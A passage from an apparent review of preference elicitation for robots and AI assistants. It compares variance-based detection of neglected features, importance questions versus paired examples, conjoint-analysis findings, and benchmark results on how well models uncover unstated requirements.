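Common sense was nearly enough for GPT-5.5 to predict where someone keeps the eggs, but not whether they tidy up before or after eating. The logs describe every action perfectly, and a real robot could not count on that. Scores were lower from video, which suggests that recognising what the user did is now the harder problem. Even with perfect logs, GPT-5.5, which could not ask questions, got about one preference in seven wrong.

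Hwang and colleagues also avoid asking clarifying questions. Their system shows a language model the demonstrated path beside the shortest path between the same two points, and the model explains the difference. Peng and colleagues leave out this information, telling GPT-4 only that the user's behaviour changed and not how. If several explanations fit, Hwang and colleagues' system trains on all of them, which gives it more training data but doesn't show which explanation is the user's.

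### Stating a preference or editing a list

To study personal preferences, Peng and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each read six short stories about situations that could affect which dish they wanted the robot to use, such as having guests over for dinner or needing to store food. In one condition, participants described their preference in about a sentence. In the other, they edited a list of relevant features that GPT-4 had generated from the instruction alone, until it contained everything that mattered to them. They could consult the full list of features, which had up to 48 objects and 17 colours and textures.

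Participants rated stating a preference as significantly less demanding, mentally and physically. They also reported feeling much less rushed and frustrated, and putting in much less effort. They rated their own performance about the same in both conditions. The researchers admit the result is unsurprising, since writing a sentence is easier than checking dozens of words.

Robots trained on the stated preferences succeeded more often than robots that used GPT-4's best guess, the instruction alone or complete images. The researchers describe the instruction-only robot as the strongest of those three alternatives. If so, guessing a personal preference was no better than ignoring it, which is a good reason to ask.

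The study used the participants' edited lists as the ground truth, so a robot scored well if GPT-4 could turn a person's sentence into roughly the list that the same person had made. This fairly tests whether a short answer carries the information in a long one. But it treats the edited list as correct by definition, so the study can't show which method captures people's wishes better. If someone forgot a feature when editing the list, a robot that correctly inferred it from their sentence would lose points. The list may also reflect some of GPT-4's first guess.

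A program, not the participants, produced the demonstrations, and every scenario called for the robot to ask a question. The study therefore tests how the robot uses an answer, but not whether it can tell when to ask a real person.

### What a demonstrator holds steady

Users sometimes change their behaviour for no reason. A careless user may give two demonstrations in similar rooms that differ enough to trigger the first step of Peng and colleagues' method, and GPT-4 will then supply a preference the user doesn't have. Merker and colleagues, who describe the robot that carries coffee past a laptop, start from the possibility of carelessness in their method, ambiguity-sensitive querying.

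Its premise is that people keep a feature steady when they are controlling it and let it drift when they aren't. Variation therefore suggests that the user is neglecting a feature, whereas in the drill example it suggested that something mattered. Both can be true because they concern different quantities. When the laptop moves, a user who always keeps the cup 40 centimetres from it will change the cup's path but not that distance.

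*Shades of Success* (2026) describes earlier research that treated consistency as a sign of importance to work out which variables a robot should control and how tightly it should follow a demonstrated movement. Merker and colleagues use the same idea to decide what to ask.

### The variance test

For each feature, the program calculates the variance across the demonstrations:

s² = Σ (x − mean)² / (n − 1)

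Here x is the feature's value in one demonstration and n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup's average distance from the laptop is 10, 26, 30, 38 and 46 centimetres. The mean is 30, and the squared differences from it are 400, 16, 0, 64 and 256, which add up to 736. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 184.

That number means little without something to compare it with, because features differ in their units and in how much they vary naturally. The program therefore needs to know how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. With invented reference values, the comparison might look like this:

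| Feature | Variance measured | Typical when attended to | Typical when neglected | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 184 | 40 | 200 | neglected, by 63 to 1 |
| Distance from human (cm) | 30 | 35 | 220 | attended to, by 9 to 1 |
| Tilt of cup (degrees) | 2.5 | 3 | 60 | attended to, by 82 to 1 |

The last column compares how likely the measured variance is under each explanation. It assumes that the variances follow a chi-squared distribution, as variances calculated from small samples usually do. Merker and colleagues found that this assumption roughly held in their simulations. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user neglected the laptop is now 63/64, or about 98%.

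The reference values come from simulated demonstrators. With four features, there are 16 combinations a demonstrator could attend to, from none to all four. For each combination, the program generates 20 demonstrations by a demonstrator who attends strongly to those features and ignores the rest. It then draws ten of the 20 at random, records each feature's variance, and repeats this 500 times. For the laptop, the variances from the eight combinations that include it form the "attended to" distribution, and those from the other eight form the "neglected" one.

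Merker and colleagues present the test as a search over every possible set of neglected features, and point out that the number of sets doubles with each added feature. But they also assume that the variances are independent once we know which features the user attended to. Unless the prior probabilities link the features, the best set is then every feature that looks neglected when tested alone, so a program could easily test 30 features one at a time.

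The independence assumption is doubtful in practice, as they acknowledge. If the laptop is next to the person, a user who keeps the cup away from the person will also hold it at a steady distance from the laptop without thinking about the laptop.

The test would probably also miss a feature that could not vary in the demonstrations. If the laptop is always in the far corner, the low variance looks as if the demonstrator was carefully controlling the feature.

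### Leaving out irrelevant features

The distance from an apple on the table will vary widely too, because hardly anyone cares about it. If the robot asked about everything that varied, it would waste the user's time with questions about apples and forks. So before the variance test, GPT-5.2 reads a description of the task and judges each candidate feature separately. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to often lead to a clearly bad outcome. The prompt tells the model to drop any feature it is unsure about.

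This limits the number of questions, but it is a strange rule for a system meant to ask about things it is unsure of. A user who cares about something unusual, such as whether a bowl belonged to their grandmother, will never be asked about it. The filter also works only on an existing list of features, although Peng and colleagues use a language model to add missing ones in their work on contrastive explanations.

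### Indifference and neglect

Once the distance from the laptop has passed the filter and failed the variance test, the robot still doesn't know whether the user cares about it. The reason is visible in the formula for how people choose paths. Merker and colleagues give each feature an attention level β as well as a weight θ:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β · θ · φ)

As before, φ is the feature's value for the path. The attention level β and the weight θ appear only as a product. For example, one user may care a great deal about the laptop but not be thinking about it (θ = 5, β = 0), while another is thinking about it but doesn't care (θ = 0, β = 1). The product is zero for both, so they choose paths with the same probabilities.

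The robot can tell these two users apart by asking a question, because the question changes their attention level. It fills in a fixed template, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that take this feature into account. If both users now attend to the laptop, β is 1 for each of them and the products become 5 and 0. The first user starts avoiding the laptop, while the second demonstrates the task as before. A new demonstration takes more effort than a yes-or-no answer, but it gives the robot evidence about the size of the weight.

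The robot can't observe attention, so it has to assume that its question directed the user's attention as intended. If the user misunderstands the request or is still distracted, the robot will again conclude that the user doesn't care about a feature they merely overlooked, and it will be more confident in that mistake. In a later study with 12 people and a real robot, participants interpreted the request in different ways.

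### Combining old and new demonstrations

A user who concentrates on the laptop may pay less attention to the cup. If the robot treated all the demonstrations alike, the old ones would make the laptop look unimportant, and the new ones would make keeping the cup upright look unimportant.

Merker and colleagues therefore give the two groups different attention levels. In the original demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for the other features, and in the new ones it is the reverse. The program then looks for the single set of weights θ that best explains both groups. When β is low, a feature has little influence on the predicted choice of path, so values the demonstrator was careless about hardly affect the feature's weight. The researchers chose the low and high levels by trying different values on simulated demonstrations they had set aside.

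If the robot wrongly decides that the user paid no attention to whether the cup was upright, it will largely disregard what the original demonstrations showed about keeping it upright.

### Simulations with four and eight features

The main simulation used the coffee task and its four features. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two of the features, then up to five more when the robot asked. In these, the user attended only to the features the robot had named. Ignoring features completely is harsher than real life, where people would probably not forget the cup altogether.

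The researchers scored the result by calculating how good the robot's 20 highest-rated test paths were according to the user's true weights. They compared the method with asking about random features and with an ideal version that was given the features the user had ignored.

With one ignored feature, the variance-based method beat random questions whichever feature was ignored, and came close to the ideal version. With two ignored features, it beat random questions for all six pairs, though by varying amounts. Height above the table was a partial exception, because the robot did well on it before asking anything. Paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too. A feature can therefore be underspecified without causing bad behaviour, in which case asking about it gains little.

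The eight-feature version added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, none of which mattered to the user. After GPT-5.2 filtered the features, the method matched or beat random questions in every case.

These results show that the variance test works when its assumptions hold. The simulated users followed the same rule as the demonstrators who supplied the reference values, and they ignored features completely rather than partly. Random questions are also an easy baseline to beat. When users ignore one of eight features, a random question is about the right feature one time in eight and about an irrelevant object half the time.

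The simulations leave out the case that motivates the method, in which a feature seems relevant and varies widely but doesn't matter to the user. The simulated user cared about all four of the original features, and the filter was meant to remove features that didn't matter before the variance test. The argument that a question separates indifference from neglect is sound if the user responds as the formula assumes, but these simulations don't test it.

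### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same researchers use the variance test to decide what to compare. The robot shows two paths and the user picks the better one, without having to move the arm again. Before choosing the first pair, the program revises its estimates of the weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-controlled features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then selects pairs by expected information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions tend to be about them.

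The standard method is a stronger baseline than random questioning because it also selects pairs by information gain, but it starts from unedited beliefs. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the version with edited beliefs scored 13.0% higher on average after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the user had ignored both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

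If the diagnosis is wrong, the program may ask unnecessary questions. In some of the coffee set-ups, the variance test flagged a feature that the user had in fact controlled well, and the program threw away a good estimate of that feature's weight. The robot then started with a lower score than a version with the correct diagnosis, and needed several comparisons to relearn what the demonstrations had already shown. Merker and colleagues suggest revising the diagnosis as the user answers, but their program doesn't do this yet.

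## Asking about importance or showing contrasting examples

A robot that is unsure about a feature can name it and let the user respond, or show two paths that differ in it and let the user pick one. Systems that put their questions in words have the same choice. Suppose a program is helping someone find a flat and doesn't know how they feel about commuting. It could ask, "How much does commuting time matter to you?" Or it could show these two flats and ask which one they prefer:

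| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Commute each way | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Monthly rent | £1,100 | £950 |

### What the system learns from each answer

A user who picks flat A is willing to pay at least £150 a month to save 25 minutes, or £6 a minute. If the same user switches to the cheaper flat when the gap in rent grows to £250, the figure must be below £10. After two answers, the system can judge flats it hasn't shown. A commute that is 10 minutes shorter is worth an extra £40 in rent to this user, but not an extra £120. (This assumes that every minute is worth the same and that the user makes no mistakes. OPEN, the system from Handa and colleagues that chooses pairs by expected information gain, treats each choice as evidence and not as a strict limit.)

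A user who says commute time matters "a lot" might value a minute at £3 or at £20. A rating such as "8 out of 10" isn't much better, because the importance of a feature depends on how much it varies. For example, a user might value a minute at £6 and be choosing among flats whose rents differ by up to £500. If the commutes run from 20 to 30 minutes, the largest difference in commute is worth £60, or 11% of the total for rent and commute. If they run from 20 to 80 minutes, it is worth £360, or 42%. The user's tastes are the same in both cases. Anyone who gives a rating has to imagine some range of flats, and the rating doesn't show which range they had in mind.

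However, one abstract answer can cover many situations. If the system asks how much the commute matters, a user might reply, "It doesn't matter, I work from home." The system can then ignore the commute in every flat it considers, and can infer that the user probably wants space for a desk. If it had shown this user the pair instead, they would have picked flat B, and the system would have learned only that a minute is worth less than £6 to them, which is also true of someone who would pay £5. With ten features, the system has nine exchange rates to learn and may need several pairs for each, so ruling out half the features by asking saves a lot of questions.

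A question about importance is quicker to read than a pair of contrasting examples, but to answer it the user has to turn a vague feeling into a word or a number. With the pair, they only have to decide which flat they would rather live in.

### When the examples differ in something else

A user's choice between two flats shows how much they value a shorter commute only if the system knows every other difference between the flats. Suppose a language model turns the table into two short adverts and adds that flat B is on a quiet, leafy street. The user values a minute at £8 and quiet at £80 a month. Flat A's commute is 25 minutes shorter, which is worth £200 to them and costs £150, so without the added detail they would have preferred flat A by £50. The quiet street makes flat B better by £30, so they pick flat B, and the system wrongly concludes that they value a minute at less than £6.

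If such details are random, their effects tend to cancel out over many pairs. But a language model may describe every distant flat as quiet, because distant flats often are, and then more questions only make the system more confident in its mistake. OPEN could have the same problem, since GPT-4 writes an example article for each option. An article meant to represent "science, in depth" also needs a specific topic, such as whales, and a user may pick the article because they like that topic.

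The position of an option can affect whether people choose it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. A system can guard against this by shuffling the options. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a similar precaution for language models that compare options. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the program keeps only the judgements that agree.

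### How well people know their own weights

The stockings study was part of a wider argument against asking people why they prefer something. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause that kind of judgement, not by observing what caused it. If so, their explanations are right only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

In their most detailed test, participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Their accounts of the intelligence rating closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic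 she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. People who had never seen the file and guessed how such details would affect the ratings gave nearly the same answers as the participants.

This is weaker evidence against importance questions than it may seem. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it reveals little about how well any one person knows their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The features of a flat, such as rent and commute, are mostly obvious reasons for wanting it, so a person who chooses by them is better able to say so than someone influenced by the order of the stockings.

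Market researchers have a more direct test, called conjoint analysis. People choose repeatedly between products whose features vary systematically, and a program infers the feature weights that best explain their choices. Researchers can then compare these weights with the ones people state. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) made this comparison for schools, and *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) made it for films and rental homes.

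| | Schools | Homes to rent | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 14, from sets of three | 100, from pairs | 100, from pairs |
| Features | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average correlation of stated and revealed weights | 0.34 to 0.54 in four studies | 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies | 0.57 |
| Correlation calculated | across people, for each feature | across features, for each person | across features, for each person |

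The school figures, except for the correlations, come from the first of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies. Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that people don't know their own weights very well, while Morris and colleagues concluded that people often know them accurately. Some of the disagreement comes from the type of correlation, shown in the last row. A correlation across features is high if people know that rent matters more to them than the balcony, but a correlation across people is high only if those who say they care more about rent than others do really care more. Knowing how one compares with other people is harder, and it is closer to what a system needs if it already has a good idea of what most people want.

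The school correlations also have a lower ceiling because the program can't recover weights exactly from 14 choices. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly, the average correlation in the first study was only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. The stated and revealed weights predicted different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions.

Morris and colleagues' figures could also be inflated because about half the participants in the home studies seemed to use a single feature, so they only had to name it to get a correlation near 1. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices, which is hard to explain if people merely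 guess at their own reasons as an outsider would.

Contrasting examples work poorly with people who choose by a single feature. If someone always takes the flat with the shorter commute, whatever the rent, no difference in rent will change their choice. A program that looks for one will keep raising the rent on that flat until it is no longer plausible. The person could have said in one answer that they just want the shortest commute. Only 40% of the participants in Morris and colleagues' studies appeared to weigh all the features and add them up, which is how most of the systems described so far assume people choose.

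In both sets of studies, people stated their weights after making the choices, which probably helped them. A user who has to answer an importance question before seeing any flats has less information to draw on. In a student thesis with a much less favourable result, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine features and then rank the features. Their top-ranked feature matched the one inferred from their choices only 12.9% of the time, when random guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so the mismatch may be due as much to errors in the inferred weights as to errors in people's rankings.

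Direct questions have done better when researchers judge them by how well they predict choices. *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches* (Sattler and Hensel-Börner, 2007) points out that empirical studies have often failed to find conjoint surveys more accurate than asking people to rate features. Conjoint surveys take more time and money, and they became popular because researchers assumed they were more accurate.

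Together, these studies support asking people how important a feature is, at least when they can easily name it, but they don't support relying on the exact numbers people give.

### Noticing a requirement

Examples can also help people notice a requirement they hadn't thought of, or realize they were wrong about what they want, however well they know their weights. In Li and colleagues' study, one participant's own rule excluded the .edu address they later accepted. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite earlier work in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but preferred a more cautious one when they could compare the two. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) gives the example of a user who says they like essays full of adjectives, then reconsiders after reading the highest-scoring essays.

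An importance question can also remind the user of something they hadn't considered, such as commuting, but only if the question names it. Comparing two real flats might remind them that they need somewhere to keep a bicycle, even though neither they nor the system had mentioned it.

### OPEN's user study

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN by comparing questions that showed pairs of examples with open-ended questions. Native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, answered one kind of question for five minutes. Each participant then chose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times, based on their headlines and opening lines. The articles' topics ranged from what to cook that week to the fighting in Myanmar.

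The researchers measured how much prediction accuracy improved over the conversation, giving more credit to earlier improvements. They tested six combinations of questions and predictor. In three, OPEN's statistical program predicted the choices from its learned weights, and in the other three, GPT-4 predicted them directly from the conversation.

| Questions | Predictor | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
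| Pairs chosen by OPEN, put into words | OPEN | 44 | best of the six |
| Pairs written by GPT-4 | OPEN | 48 | worse than OPEN's pairs |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, shown as raw feature vectors | OPEN | 39 | significantly worse than the same kind of pairs in words |
| Open-ended questions from GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 | much better than either kind of pair with this predictor |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, put into words | GPT-4 | 44 | worse than with OPEN's predictor |
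| Pairs written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 | worse than open-ended questions |

Which form of question looks better therefore depends on what the system does with the answers. GPT-4 could presumably do more with "I follow climate research and skip anything about celebrities" than with a series of As and Bs, because those choices are only useful if something keeps track of the weights. OPEN's program does that, but it can't read free text. Handa and colleagues didn't combine open-ended questions with the statistical predictor, though they suggest trying it, so their best result doesn't prove that pairs are the better question. A current model might also make better use of the pairs than GPT-4 did.

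The raw feature vectors were lists of ones and zeros showing which of the ten features each option had. Participants had a key to the features but had to work out for themselves what the options would be like. One wrote, "I was thoroughly confused, however I think I figured it out and clicked accordingly." OPEN's usual pairs also come with example articles, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the wording from that of the examples. It does show that a theoretically optimal pair can be a bad question if people can't picture the options.

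Participants who answered open-ended questions complained that GPT-4 repeated itself, and one felt that it had its "own 'agenda'". Those who answered GPT-4's pairs thought the questions had covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles. Participants reported similar mental effort whichever kind of question they answered.

### Rankings and weights

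Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. They turned each ranking into two sets of weights, one falling steadily down the list and the other falling exponentially. Neither set predicted the participants' choices as well as the weights OPEN had learned. The researchers concluded that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences.

Some of the loss comes from using a ranking at all. Suppose flat A is better on commute, and flat B is better on rent and size, each by one unit. Two users could both rank commute first, rent second and size third, yet choose different flats. Weights of 5, 4 and 3 favor B by 7 to 5, while weights of 5, 2 and 1 favor A by 5 to 3. Handa and colleagues checked this by reducing OPEN's learned weights to a ranking, and found that the predictions got worse too.

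A ranking by importance also leaves out whether someone likes or dislikes a feature. Someone who hates celebrity news might rank it near the top, because it strongly affects what they read, or at the bottom, because they don't want any. The result is a good reason not to replace weights with rankings, but it doesn't show that people would do badly if a system asked them whether they like or dislike each feature and roughly how much.

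### Naming the feature or watching the robot

Merker and colleagues used a real robot to test whether naming the neglected feature, as their method does, helps people, or whether they can see the problem for themselves. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug across a table. The researchers told them beforehand that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people.

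Every participant taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug in the way it had learned so far. In the third, it said which feature it was uncertain about: the distance to the laptop in one task and to a person in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task. The robot learned a new reward from these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

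| | Request only | Watching the robot | Naming the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The reward runs from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best, so naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour by about 2% of the possible range. The other two conditions made it slightly worse. The differences in reward between naming the feature and each alternative were highly significant (p < 0.001), but the differences in workload and preference were not.

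Most of this benefit seems to come from weighting old and new demonstrations differently, which the robot did only when it had named a feature. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). Perhaps participants covered the neglected feature anyway because they had just heard all four objectives, but with only 12 people, the study could also have missed a real difference.

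Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named the feature, since otherwise there is no way to tell what people were attending to. Their data partly support this. People who heard the name mostly said they had emphasised that feature, and they controlled the other features less carefully. People who instead watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

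The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. In normal use, the variance test would sometimes pick the wrong one. The study therefore shows how much naming the right feature helps, but not how much the method would help once its errors are included.

Even when the robot named the correct feature, participants interpreted the name differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. In the task about the person, the standard deviation across participants of the distance the robot had named was 4.5 times as large as when the robot only made a request, and 3.2 times as large as when participants watched the robot. A user asked "How much does commuting time matter?" may similarly wonder whether the walk to the station counts.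 Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the name.

People who preferred to watch the robot said watching gave them something concrete to correct. One described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". But they saw only one path at a time, so the study doesn't compare an abstract question with a pair of contrasting examples.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

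Basu and colleagues combined the two forms. Their system shows two ways a car could drive in the same traffic and asks which the user prefers. It then asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference between the options:

P(user names feature f) ∝ exp(β · θ_f · |difference in f|)

Here θ_f is the feature's weight, and β is how reliably people identify the right feature. In this invented example, flat A has a shorter commute and a balcony, and flat B is cheaper. The numbers are each feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the flats:

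| | Commuter | Gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter commute (favours A) | 3 | 1 |
| Balcony (favours A) | 1 | 3 |
| Lower rent (favours B) | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing A | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of naming the commute | 67% | 9% |

Flat A scores two points higher than the other flat for both users, so the choice alone can't distinguish them. If the user also names the commute, the odds shift to more than 7 to 1 in favour of the commuter (with β set to 1). The extra question would add much less with the original two flats. They differ only in commute and rent, so picking flat A already shows that the commute outweighed the rent.

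In simulations with seven driving features, such as speed and distance from other cars, the combined questions recovered the true weights faster than comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues then tested both methods on ten students, who each answered 20 questions of each kind. The students later watched pairs of drives in ten new situations, with one drive in each pair planned from each set of learned weights. They chose the drive based on the combined questions 74% of the time.

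The study matched the number of questions but not the time people spent on them. A combined question requires two answers, so 30 plain comparisons might have done as well as 20 combined questions. The participants didn't seem to mind the extra work, and rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness. But there were only ten participants, all students who drove and were comfortable with the features.

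The feature questions may also have improved the comparisons. In a small pilot study, people's choices between drives matched their true preferences much better when the system also asked which feature decided their choice. Under the fitted model, people would pick the better of two drives one point apart in reward over 99% of the time, up from 83% with comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the combined method selects pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

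People can't always say what they based a choice on, so Basu and colleagues also let simulated users answer "I don't know". This helped because users gave no answer instead of an unreliable one. But when the researchers programmed the system to anticipate these answers in choosing its questions, it learned much less. They hadn't expected this, and suggest that their measure of a good question didn't work well with their model of people's uncertainty.

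### Choosing and mixing the forms

An importance question is most useful early on, when the list of features is long and many may not matter to this user. It also suits a firm requirement, such as a flat without stairs, where there is no trade-off to measure. Once it is clear that two features both matter and that the best options conflict on them, a pair of examples is a better way to find out how much of one the user would give up for the other. Examples also help with qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as a lively neighbourhood.

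A system can therefore use one form after the other. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. *Let Me Clarify* likewise treats listing the features as a step before learning what the user likes and dislikes. For the flat, the program could ask about the commute and ignore it if the user works from home. Otherwise, it could show flats A and B and ask why the user chose one over the other.

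That last question also checks the examples. If a user picks flat B and says "the quiet street", the advert contained an unintended difference, and the program can discard the choice as evidence about commuting. But this works only if the user can answer freely. In Basu and colleagues' study, participants had to pick from the seven features the car already used, so someone who preferred a drive for any other reason could only name the wrong feature or skip the question.

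## Features the system has not thought of

Any system that uses answers to choose from a list of possibilities, like the car in Basu and colleagues' study, is limited by that list. It can be unsure whether a feature matters only if the feature is on the list.

### Certain and wrong

The accounts of the user's wishes that a system can represent make up its hypothesis space. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by how likely that hypothesis made the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

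P(h | answer) ∝ P(answer | h) · P(h)

A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user says. The user's answers also can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that the system never represented, because the update rule never calculates a probability for it.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee considers only two preferences the user might have, "keep the cup upright" and "stay near the table", but the user actually wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. The robot shows the user three pairs of paths. In each pair, the path farther from the laptop also happens to keep the cup more upright, so the user picks it. A user who cared about keeping the cup upright would make each of these choices 80% of the time, and one who cared about staying near the table would make them 20% of the time. Each answer therefore favours "upright" by 4 to 1.

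| Answers | Odds for "upright" | Probability of "upright" | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98% | 0.11 bits |

The robot is now about 98% sure, so it stops asking and carries a perfectly level cup over the laptop.

Expected information gain doesn't prevent this, because it averages over the same two hypotheses. If the robot considered asking "Does anything else matter?", the answer would be "no" under both hypotheses, so the question would score 0 bits even if the person's actual answer would reveal a missing feature.

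Even a small starting probability would make a difference. Suppose the robot had started with a 2% probability that the user cared about the laptop, and a user who did care would make each choice 99% of the time. The three answers would raise that probability to only 7%, but the robot would then have a reason to show a pair in which the more upright path goes closer to the laptop. If the user twice chose the less upright path, the probability would rise to about 63% (assuming both paths are equally close to the table).

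### Where features go missing

OPEN has a fixed list of ten features, so it can't learn about any others. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidates, and their relevance filter may remove the feature the user cares about. KnowNo has a similar limit with actions. If none of the four actions the model writes is right, changing the threshold can't add the right one to the prediction set.

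The remedy depends on why the feature is missing. If the laptop is not on the list but the robot's data include its position, a few lines of code can calculate the distance to the laptop and add it. But if the user cares about the coffee's temperature and the robot has no thermometer, adding "temperature" to the list achieves little. The robot would need a new sensor or would have to ask the user every time.

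Sometimes the user hasn't thought of the feature either, as with the GATE participant who forgot about .edu addresses. Asking users what they want won't reveal such a feature, so the system has to suggest it or show an example that brings it to mind.

### A "none of these" answer

KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets the user reject everything the model has proposed. This is easy to add, and it works when all the options are visibly wrong. In the coffee example, though, one path in each pair suited the user well, so they had no reason to reject both.

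A system can also include "something else" among its hypotheses. A hypothesis with no content makes no predictions, so the system has to assign it some, such as a 50% chance of either answer. If "something else" starts at 10% in the coffee example, the three answers reduce it to 5%, because "upright" happened to predict them better. If both named hypotheses then gave each of the next three answers only a 20% chance, "something else" would rise to 45%. The robot would then have evidence that a feature was missing, but no indication of which one.

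### Open-ended questions

An open-ended question lets the user name a feature the system has missed. Participants in the GATE study, for example, mentioned the thief's motive and the damage to the shop. But this works only if the user has the feature in mind and can describe it, and the interviewer usually has to raise the right subject.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, tested whether models raise the right subjects. They took detailed descriptions of 101 websites and removed 632 requirements, about six per site. For example, the user might ask for a site that produces stock reports without saying what the reports should contain. Seven models interviewed a simulated user, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. These are the results for four of them:

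| Model | Average turns | All requirements found | Interaction | Content | Visual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best of the seven models but found only a third of the requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns but found only about one requirement per site. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned before each question, it ended its interviews after about six turns and found only 19% of the requirements.

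The simulated user makes the test harder than some real conversations because it never volunteers anything. The program gives it at most one relevant requirement per question, so "Is there anything else I should know?" can't produce the long answer a talkative customer might give. But the difference may not be large. When Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with real people, the simulated user stayed silent in only 13% of the turns where the real person had revealed a requirement.

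Some preferences are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares a model that judges stories by criteria people can articulate with a fuller model of their preferences. In one set of 22 stories, each model ranked the other's favourite around tenth. Across 7,236 stories, the first model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the fuller one favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. An interviewer who asks readers what they like may hear about plot but learn little about their taste in prose. Showing readers contrasting examples could reveal more, if the system can represent features such as rhythm or voice.

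A model can propose requirements that users haven't thought of. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a system that reads a company's conversations about planned software and suggests requirements that nobody mentioned. Some suggestions sounded plausible but didn't fit the company's tools, processes or data. The system also misread remarks ending in "right?" as requests to automate tasks that the company had already automated. The paper recommends that experts check the suggestions and present them to the people concerned as ideas to discuss.

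### When nothing on the list explains the user

A robot could save its open-ended questions for when its list seems wrong. The odds can't show this, because they only compare the hypotheses with each other. If one hypothesis makes an answer 80% likely and the other makes it 20% likely, the odds are 4 to 1. They are also 4 to 1 if the figures are 4% and 1%, but then neither hypothesis explains the user's answer well.

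Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a method that keeps track of how well the hypotheses fit. It adds a number β to the exponential rule for how people choose paths:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the path under θ)

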